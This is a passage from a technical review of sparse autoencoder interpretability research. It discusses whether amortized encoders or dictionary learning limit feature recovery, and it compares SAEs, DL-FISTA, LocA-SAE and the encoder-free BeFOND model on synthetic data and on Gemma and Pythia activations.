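Even where the dictionary is clearly bad, replacing the encoder after training cannot show that the encoder was harmless, because the atoms learned from the encoder's codes. With the code $z$ held fixed, a gradient step on the squared error changes atom $j$ by

$$\Delta d_j = \eta\, z_j\,(x - Dz) .$$

Each dictionary atom moves toward the part of the input that the code leaves unexplained, in proportion to its coefficient. If the encoder activates the wrong latents or gives them the wrong strengths, the atoms move in the wrong directions.

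Suppose an SAE begins training with the three true atoms at 120 degrees in both its encoder and its decoder. For the input $1.0\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$, its ReLU encoder returns (0.8, 0, 0), which leaves

$$x - Dz = 0.2\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_2 .$$

The update turns the first atom toward the second, although the first atom was already correct. If $1.0\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_3$ were equally common, its updates would turn the atom just as far the other way, and the two effects would cancel. But the compositional test withholds that pair from training, so nothing cancels the error. A solver that returned the true code would leave no residual, so the atom would not move.

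Training also changes the encoder, which could learn to compute the coefficient of concept 1 correctly on the training pairs. But concept 2 occurs with both of the other concepts, and no single ReLU latent gives its coefficient correctly in both cases. Some errors in the codes would therefore remain, and the dictionary would adapt to them.

Another of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues started DL-FISTA from trained SAE dictionaries, which improved once a solver supplied the codes. With 100 concepts, the TopK dictionary began at an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations and reached 0.94 within five rounds of dictionary updates. A random dictionary began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. The ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries gave DL-FISTA a head start of 20 to 50 rounds and ended at the same MCC as the random one.

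This does not prove that the encoder had limited them, since DL-FISTA also changed the sparsity penalty and how the atoms were updated. A clean test would train two dictionaries with the same data, sparsity objective and update rule, taking the codes from an encoder for one and a solver for the other. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* does report that several faults of SAEs became less severe as reliance on amortized inference decreased.

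A stronger encoder might not solve the problem. In the version with three concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder. The new encoder recovered the codes almost perfectly on the training pairs, but assigned every input from the new pair to a combination it had seen in training. They conclude that reducing the amortization error is not enough for generalization to new combinations.

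However, the error had shrunk only on the kinds of input seen in training. Together, the two training pairs include all three concepts, so a linear decoder that reconstructs them from nearly correct codes must have nearly correct atoms. A solver using those atoms should recover the new pair. The failure in this experiment therefore seems to come from the encoder, and it would count as an amortization gap under the formal definition if the gap is measured on the new inputs.

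### Two abstracts with opposite conclusions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain the SAEs' failures differently in different versions of their paper. In the abstract published in the August 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, they attribute the failures to amortization. They describe the amortization gap as larger than all other sources of error and report that per-input inference substantially improves results on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In the abstract presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they instead name dictionary learning as the limiting factor and say that the failure is "not an amortisation problem". They keep this second conclusion in an October 2026 revision.

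The observations behind the two abstracts are easier to reconcile than the conclusions, because better inference can improve an SAE's codes substantially and still leave them far worse than the oracle's. The main text of the October version says that FISTA on a frozen dictionary brings no meaningful improvement, but an appendix says that it consistently improves on the SAEs, especially on new combinations. The TopK result and the gain from 0.25 to 0.4 support the appendix.

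The October version also says that an amortization gap persists as the data grow, which must mean the recovery gap. It still calls the encoder the bottleneck in the passage on the number of dimensions. The introduction is closer to being consistent, because it gives the cause as the "amortisation of dictionary learning", and so the encoder could be harming the dictionary during training.

### Small differences on language models

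Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on two language models. They trained classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets and report these average accuracies, in percent:

| Model | DL-FISTA | TopK SAE | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |

DL-FISTA had the highest score on both models, but it beat the linear probe by only 0.17 percentage points on each. On Pythia, with 1,000 test examples per dataset, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000. It beat the TopK SAE on Gemma by more, 1.16 points. DL-FISTA and the SAE each learned their own dictionary, so this lead could come from better atoms, better inference or both.

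The Pythia experiment also trained the methods on only 50,000 tokens, while Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs on at least 5 million activation vectors. A shortage of data probably favours DL-FISTA, which in the synthetic tests learned from far fewer examples than the SAEs did.

More importantly, the training and test texts came from the same distribution. Based on the synthetic experiments, sparse coding should have its main advantage on new combinations of concepts, which these datasets do not test. The results do show that DL-FISTA can produce useful codes on a real model, but a linear probe can also do this without a dictionary.

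### What probes on raw activations can show

The paper partly responded to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether SAE latents make it easier to train classifiers that detect a property of a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. If an SAE separates a model's concepts, a classifier should be able to learn from a few relevant latents, which might help when labels are scarce or unreliable.

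They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. The alternatives, including ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, used the raw activations.

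Kantamneni and colleagues selected the best method for each task on separate validation data, once with SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without, and then compared the two selections on the test data. Picking the winner on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more methods to try. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure selected an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly when SAEs were available.

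SAEs did not help under harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE classifiers did better on some tasks but not on average. For eight tasks, they also changed the test inputs, for example by translating texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On these inputs, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

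They looked into the last result by asking a language model which of a classifier's eight latents were relevant to the task. For detecting the phrase "living room", the eight included one latent for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific materials. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score by 0.024 on that task and 0.052 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Irrelevant latents were therefore part of the problem on these two tasks.

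Kantamneni and colleagues take the results as evidence that current SAEs do not improve this kind of classification, though they do not rule out other uses. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, call the paper a single rigorous data point and say that their results had become much more negative since an earlier post.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues see the same findings as a predictable result of using a "brittle, amortised encoder" instead of sparse inference, and argue that they are not evidence against superposition. This explanation fits their August abstract better than their later conclusion about dictionaries. They also argue that a linear probe can outperform SAE codes without being sufficient, since it may rely on combinations of concepts that happen to be common in its training data. Their synthetic examples show that this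 is possible.

The experiments on Gemma do not show that the encoder was at fault there. Translating a text or changing the names in it is a different kind of shift from pairing two familiar concepts for the first time. A probe on raw activations can also use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it is not restricted to 128 latents. For either reason, an SAE classifier could perform worse than the probe even if its encoder solved the sparse coding problem exactly.

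To test the encoder explanation directly, one could keep the Gemma Scope dictionaries and recompute the codes for the eight shifted tasks with a solver. Engels and colleagues made a similar swap at the same layer of the same model, and it barely improved reconstruction. A large improvement in classification would therefore be surprising, unless the encoder makes much bigger errors on the shifted texts than in their experiment.

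## Learning the dictionary with per-input inference, 2026

A solver can change a dictionary's atoms if it supplies the codes during training, but with a finished dictionary it can only use the atoms that training produced. The codes and the dictionary updates depend on each other, and Vafaii and colleagues designed BeFOND, their encoder-free model of October 2026, around this dependence. They accept the finding of Barin-Pacela and colleagues that FISTA could not make up for an SAE's poor dictionary, and argue that inference and dictionary learning have to improve together.

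Wenjie Sun, Di Wang and Lijie Hu attribute more of the problem to the encoder in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their main experiment changes the inference method but keeps the decoder fixed, so it tests how much a solver can do without influencing the atoms.

### Four faults and one encoder

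Sun and colleagues studied four common faults of SAEs: absorption, feature splitting, dead latents and dense latents, which activate on a large share of tokens. They found that making the codes sparser typically worsened several of these faults. They attribute this to training one encoder for every input under one sparsity budget, which favours codes that are good on average but worse for rare or complicated inputs.

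They measured splitting by how much the F1 for detecting a labelled concept rose when they used the best two latents instead of the best one. A large gain suggests that the concept is split. Their absorption rate measures how often related latents fire while the main latent for a concept is inactive. In one late checkpoint of a standard SAE, 35% of latents were dead, the second latent added 0.50 to the F1, and the absorption rate was 0.92.

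The link with sparsity does not in itself implicate the encoder, because sparsity rewards absorption under an exact solver too. The more relevant evidence comes from comparing ways of computing the code. In the "semi-amortized" version, ISTA starts from the encoder's output and refines it for each input. In the "non-amortized" version, a solver starts from scratch. Sun and colleagues adjusted the L1 penalty so that the methods activated similar numbers of latents. An unsigned online summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* lists these results, including some for LocA-SAE, the alternative that the paper proposes:

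| Model and SAE | Source of the code | Normalized error | Dead latents | F1 gain from a second latent | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder | 1.499 | 31% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.087 | 2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | Grouped encoders | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | Encoder | 0.341 | 10% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
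| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.236 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The improvement on Pythia is large partly because the starting normalized error, 1.499, was worse than an SAE would get by returning the same vector for every input. Refinement repaired an encoder that had failed outright, so this result is weak evidence of how much it would help one that works.

The fall in dead latents is easier to interpret. A latent is dead if its encoder direction and bias prevent it from ever activating, but its atom may still be useful. ISTA activates any atom whose inner product with the residual is large enough, even if the encoder never activated it.

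The disappearance of absorption on Gemma is harder to explain, since a better solver cannot undo absorption in the dictionary's atoms. The dictionary may have kept the features separate while the encoder failed to activate the right latents. Alternatively, the improvement may be an artifact of the absorption score, which drops to zero if refinement makes the main latent weakly active almost everywhere. Matching the overall number of active latents would not rule this out.

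For a BatchTopK SAE, going from 5 to 50 ISTA steps cut the normalized error from 0.477 to 0.046. It did not reduce absorption further, as the absorption rate went from 0.110 to 0.121. This fits the view that absorption is mostly a property of the dictionary.

Vafaii and colleagues point to less favourable results in the same paper. Solving from scratch increased splitting in a TopK SAE on Gemma and produced more dead latents in a standard SAE on Pythia, and extra ISTA steps barely changed a BatchTopK SAE's probing scores. On Pythia-160M, however, both kinds of per-input inference made targeted probes more selective and generally improved scores in intervention tests.

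### Separate budgets for groups of latents

Solving for every code was too expensive for Sun and colleagues to recommend at scale. Their compromise, the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE), starts from a trained SAE and computes an angular variance for each latent,

$$\mathrm{AVar}_j = 1 - \|\mu_j\|_2 ,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of the inputs that activate latent $j$, after scaling each to length 1. If all those inputs point the same way, the angular variance is 0. If half of them point in one direction and half in a perpendicular one, it is 0.29. Sun and colleagues take a high value as a sign that the latent responds to several unrelated things. They sort the latents into eight groups by this measure, give each group its own encoder and its own TopK limit (for example, from six active latents in one group down to one in another), and fine-tune the result with a shared decoder.

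On Pythia, LocA-SAE had no dead latents and the lowest absorption rate in the table, without any iteration. But the separate encoders may contribute little to these results. Each latent in an ordinary one-layer encoder already has its own direction and bias, so dividing the encoder matrix into eight parts leaves the same set of possible directions. If each group's encoder is linear, as the summary suggests, the real changes are the separate limits and the additional training. The limits could well reduce dead latents, since every group must use some of its latents on every input. LocA-SAE's results therefore do not show that amortized inference caused the original faults.

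Angular variance is also a doubtful measure of whether a latent has one meaning. A latent for "starts with S" should fire on words that have little else in common, so its inputs will point in many directions even if its meaning is consistent. Vafaii and colleagues report that on Gemma, LocA-SAE again eliminated dead latents but scored below the standard SAE on probing, which tests how well latents predict labelled concepts.

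### On-off latents

BeFOND uses per-input inference throughout training. It belongs to a framework called Free-energy Online Natural-gradient Dynamics (FOND), and the "Be" stands for Bernoulli, the distribution of a variable that is either 0 or 1. An earlier version of FOND also computed its codes iteratively, but learned its dictionary by backpropagating through all the inference steps. BeFOND instead updates the dictionary with a direct formula once inference has finished.

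The model assumes that each activation vector is

$$x = Dz + \epsilon, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Feature $i$ is present with prior probability $\pi_i$, independently of the others. Because $z_i$ can only be 0 or 1, the length of the atom has to carry the strength of the feature. For each input, BeFOND estimates the probability $r_i$ that each feature is present. A latent at 0.5 thus means that the model is undecided, whereas in an ordinary SAE it would mean half as much of the feature.

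BeFOND chooses these probabilities by minimizing the variational free energy. With noise of variance 1 in every dimension, and apart from a constant, this is

$$\mathcal{F} = \tfrac12\|x - Dr\|^2 + \tfrac12\sum_i \|d_i\|^2\, r_i(1-r_i) + \beta\sum_i\Big[r_i\log\frac{r_i}{\pi_i} + (1-r_i)\log\frac{1-r_i}{1-\pi_i}\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error of the average code. The second penalizes uncertainty about whether each latent is on or off, because it makes the reconstruction uncertain too. The third, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes estimates that differ from the prior. When $\beta = 1$, $\mathcal{F}$ is the negative of the lower bound that a variational autoencoder maximizes, so lowering $\mathcal{F}$ with the dictionary fixed brings the estimates closer to the exact probabilities under the model.

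Together, the first two terms remove any benefit from leaving a latent partly on. Suppose the input lies exactly halfway along an atom of length $a$. With $r = 0.5$, the average reconstruction is perfect, but the uncertainty term is $a^2/8$. With $r = 0$ or $r = 1$, the uncertainty term is zero, but the error term is $a^2/8$. The total is $a^2/8$ for every value of $r$.

### How overlapping atoms compete

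Inference works on the log-odds of each feature, $u_i = \log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}$. With the same unit noise, they change at the rate

$$\dot u_i = \underbrace{d_i^{\top}x}_{\text{drive}} - \underbrace{\sum_{j\ne i}(d_i^{\top}d_j)\,r_j}_{\text{competition}} - \underbrace{\tfrac12\|d_i\|^2}_{\text{threshold}} - \underbrace{\beta\,(u_i - u_{0,i})}_{\text{leak}} .$$

The drive is the inner product that a tied encoder would compute. The competition term subtracts what the other active atoms already account for, as ISTA does before its shrinkage step. The threshold grows with the atom's length, and the leak pulls the log-odds back toward their prior value, $u_{0,i}$.

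This is a natural-gradient update. Ordinary gradient descent on $u_i$ would multiply this expression by $r_i(1-r_i)$, which is 0.25 when $r_i$ is 0.5 but about 0.001 when $r_i$ is 0.001. Since most features are absent from most inputs, nearly all latents would change very slowly in response to evidence. A natural gradient measures each step by how much it changes the probability distribution, which removes that factor.

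In an example with two atoms, $d_1$ and $d_2$, the atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.6, each is three times as long as the noise's standard deviation, and each feature has a prior probability of 10%. If the input is exactly $d_2$, the model without competition assigns feature 1 a probability of 21%. Competition lowers this to 0.2%, but the exact probability is 2.5%. Competition corrects the false signal but lowers the probability too far, because BeFOND treats the features as independent given the input and so cannot represent "one or the other, but probably not both". Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to add interactions between pairs of latents. They also give conditions under which BeFOND is still closer to the exact probabilities, on average, than any encoder in which each latent depends on a single projection.

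The implementation by Vafaii and colleagues differs from these equations only in that the current estimate becomes the new prior after each inference step. They motivate this with a scene that persists while new observations arrive. For a single activation vector, though, it counts the same evidence again. In the example, a second full round raises the probability of feature 2 from 0.91 to 0.999. The learned prior then only sets the starting point, and the number of steps helps determine how close the feature probabilities get to 0 or 1.

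### A learning rate that does not depend on frequency

The dictionary learns from the same free energy. For one input, the update is

$$\dot D = \eta\,\big(x r^{\top} - D E\big)\,E_p^{-1},$$

where $E$ contains the expected product of every pair of latents under the inferred probabilities, and $E_p$ contains the same products under the prior. In training, the model averages $x r^{\top}$ and $E$ over a batch. The part in parentheses is close to the usual gradient step on the atoms, and the factor $E_p^{-1}$ is the new element.

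Its effect is clearest for a feature that overlaps with nothing else and is present with probability $\rho$. If $d^*$ is the best atom for it, ordinary gradient descent gives

$$\dot d = -\eta\,\rho\,(d - d^*) ,$$

so a feature on one token in 10,000 takes a hundred times as long to learn as a feature on one token in 100. Multiplying by $E_p^{-1}$ divides out $\rho$, and both features approach their best atoms at the same rate.

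Vafaii and colleagues prove this for a whole dictionary. If feature frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent 1, as in some of the synthetic tests of O'Neill and colleagues, the slowest part of a dictionary with 16,384 atoms takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest under ordinary gradient descent. Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimizer that compensates for part of this imbalance by rescaling each parameter's updates according to their recent size. In a simplified analysis of Adam, with known codes and fixed rescaling, the lower bound on this ratio is 128.

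The theorem holds the inferred codes fixed and assumes that $E$ and $E_p$ are equal. The prior treats features as independent, so $E$ and $E_p$ cannot be equal when features are correlated, as a parent and its child always are. If a feature occurs in 50 training examples, those examples limit how accurately its atom can be learned, even with a faster update.

### Recovery as overlap grows

Vafaii and colleagues first tested BeFOND on synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that co-author David Chanin helped create. They reduced the number of dimensions to increase the overlap between features, and trained 4,096 latents at each setting. BeFOND had the highest MCC at every setting and no dead latents. Its MCC declined only modestly as overlap grew.

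They then removed the competition term. Dictionary recovery got worse, and the drop grew with overlap. Putting back only the interactions that suppress other latents restored much of the lost recovery. Keeping only the interactions that excite other latents, which come from atoms pointing partly in opposite directions, activated almost the whole dictionary and did not restore recovery to a comparable degree.

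This ablation comes close to the clean comparison that the frozen-dictionary tests could not provide. With competition removed, each latent depends only on the projection of $x$ along its own atom, so BeFOND becomes a model with a tied one-layer encoder. The score measures the learned atoms, so the ablation shows that better inference during training can produce a better dictionary. It does not show how an untied encoder would have performed, since training could have turned its directions away from overlapping atoms.

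The result also qualifies the lesson from matching pursuit, whose latents got worse on this benchmark as overlap grew, even though its reconstructions improved. BeFOND also iterates, but its latents got only slightly worse, possibly because they are either on or off. Switching on an atom lowers the expected error only if the residual extends more than half the atom's length in that direction, so BeFOND gains nothing from the small accidental alignments that matching pursuit uses. The ablation of competition does not test this explanation.

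In a second experiment, the model had one latent for each of the 16,384 features. BeFOND again had the highest MCC and the highest F1, both overall and for the least frequent quarter of the features. It also needed fewer dictionary updates than separately tuned versions that used ordinary gradients.

The comparison with Matryoshka SAEs depends on the training recipe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that BatchTopK SAEs, and especially Matryoshka SAEs, have many dead latents on this benchmark when the L0 is low. These latents still fire occasionally, which suggests that training had converged to a poor solution. Adjusting the auxiliary loss, the extra term that revives dead latents, improved the Matryoshka SAEs and left fewer latents dead.

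### Half a million latents on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND, two kinds of one-pass SAE and another iterative method on residual-stream activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used 50 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms. They also evaluated the Gemma Scope SAEs, which had been trained on far more text.

Two tests from SAEBench measured the quality of the latents. One was sparse probing with a single latent, averaged over 113 tasks. The other, RAVEL, tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of something, such as the country a city belongs to, without changing its other attributes. Its disentanglement score is the average of the success rates for these two aims. With 524,288 latents, the results were:

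| Method | Inference | Training tokens | Single-latent probing accuracy | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | Iterative | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best one-pass SAE trained on the same data | Encoder | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka BatchTopK) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | Encoder | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field baseline | Iterative | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

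BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is substantial and comes from both parts of the score. It changed the target attribute more often than BatchTopK (0.800 against 0.719) and preserved other attributes better (0.854 against 0.776). Its lead in probing is 1.5 percentage points. The methods were closer in accuracy when each classifier used five latents, and their order on other measures changed with dictionary size.

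BeFOND also gained more from a larger dictionary. Between the smallest and largest sizes, its probing accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs gained about 0.6 percentage points. At 16,384 latents, BeFOND was only about 0.3 points ahead of the Matryoshka SAE. BeFOND's greater gain fits the argument about rare features, since the additional features in a larger dictionary have to come from the less common ones.

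Vafaii and colleagues emphasize that BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Gemma Scope's training data. But the Matryoshka SAE reached the same accuracy with 50 million tokens, so it needed at most about eight times as much data as BeFOND. Most of the thousandfold difference must therefore arise because this accuracy does not require the 8 billion tokens used to train Gemma Scope. These figures also make it less likely that BeFOND outperformed its competitors only because they had too little data, although Gemma Scope's SAEs differ from those competitors in design and preprocessing.

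### What produced the gain

Iteration alone cannot explain BeFOND's scores, because the mean-field baseline also refines its estimates separately for each input, yet it did worse than the best one-pass SAE on both tests. The baseline learned its dictionary with Adam and used 20 steps at evaluation, while BeFOND used 10. Its RAVEL scores also varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with 0.001 for BeFOND.

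This suggests that the dictionary update is the main difference, but the synthetic ablation shows that competition between latents matters too. The two findings are compatible if good codes help only when the learning rule can use them. Establishing this on Gemma requires also testing a one-layer encoder whose dictionary learns by BeFOND's rule. If it scored nearly as well as BeFOND, the solver would be contributing little. Vafaii and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dario Picozzi that uses a related correction for the decoder of a TopK SAE, so the combination is feasible.

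Whitening may also have helped BeFOND. Vafaii and colleagues whitened the activations, transforming them linearly to have equal variance in every direction. The best linear readout of a feature is then the atom itself, which is the direction BeFOND's drive uses. An untied encoder can learn the best readout without whitening, so whitening could have helped BeFOND more than the SAEs trained on the same data. Running all the methods on unwhitened activations would show whether it did.

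The evidence on language models also comes from a single preprint by BeFOND's developers, who tested one layer of one model. They trained BeFOND three times and each baseline five times, and the differences at the largest size are well outside the variation between runs. However, the advantage may not hold at other layers, and another team might have tuned the baselines better.

BeFOND also requires more computation per token, as its developers acknowledge. With 2,304 dimensions and 524,288 atoms, one encoder pass takes about 2.4 billion operations. Ten dense inference steps take about 48 billion, roughly twelve times as many as running Gemma 2 2B on the token. It might be possible to avoid some of that computation after training by freezing BeFOND's dictionary and fitting a one-layer encoder to reproduce its codes, much as Gregor and LeCun trained networks on the output of a solver. If the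 encoder kept most of BeFOND's advantage in probing and RAVEL, per-input inference would be necessary only while learning the dictionary.
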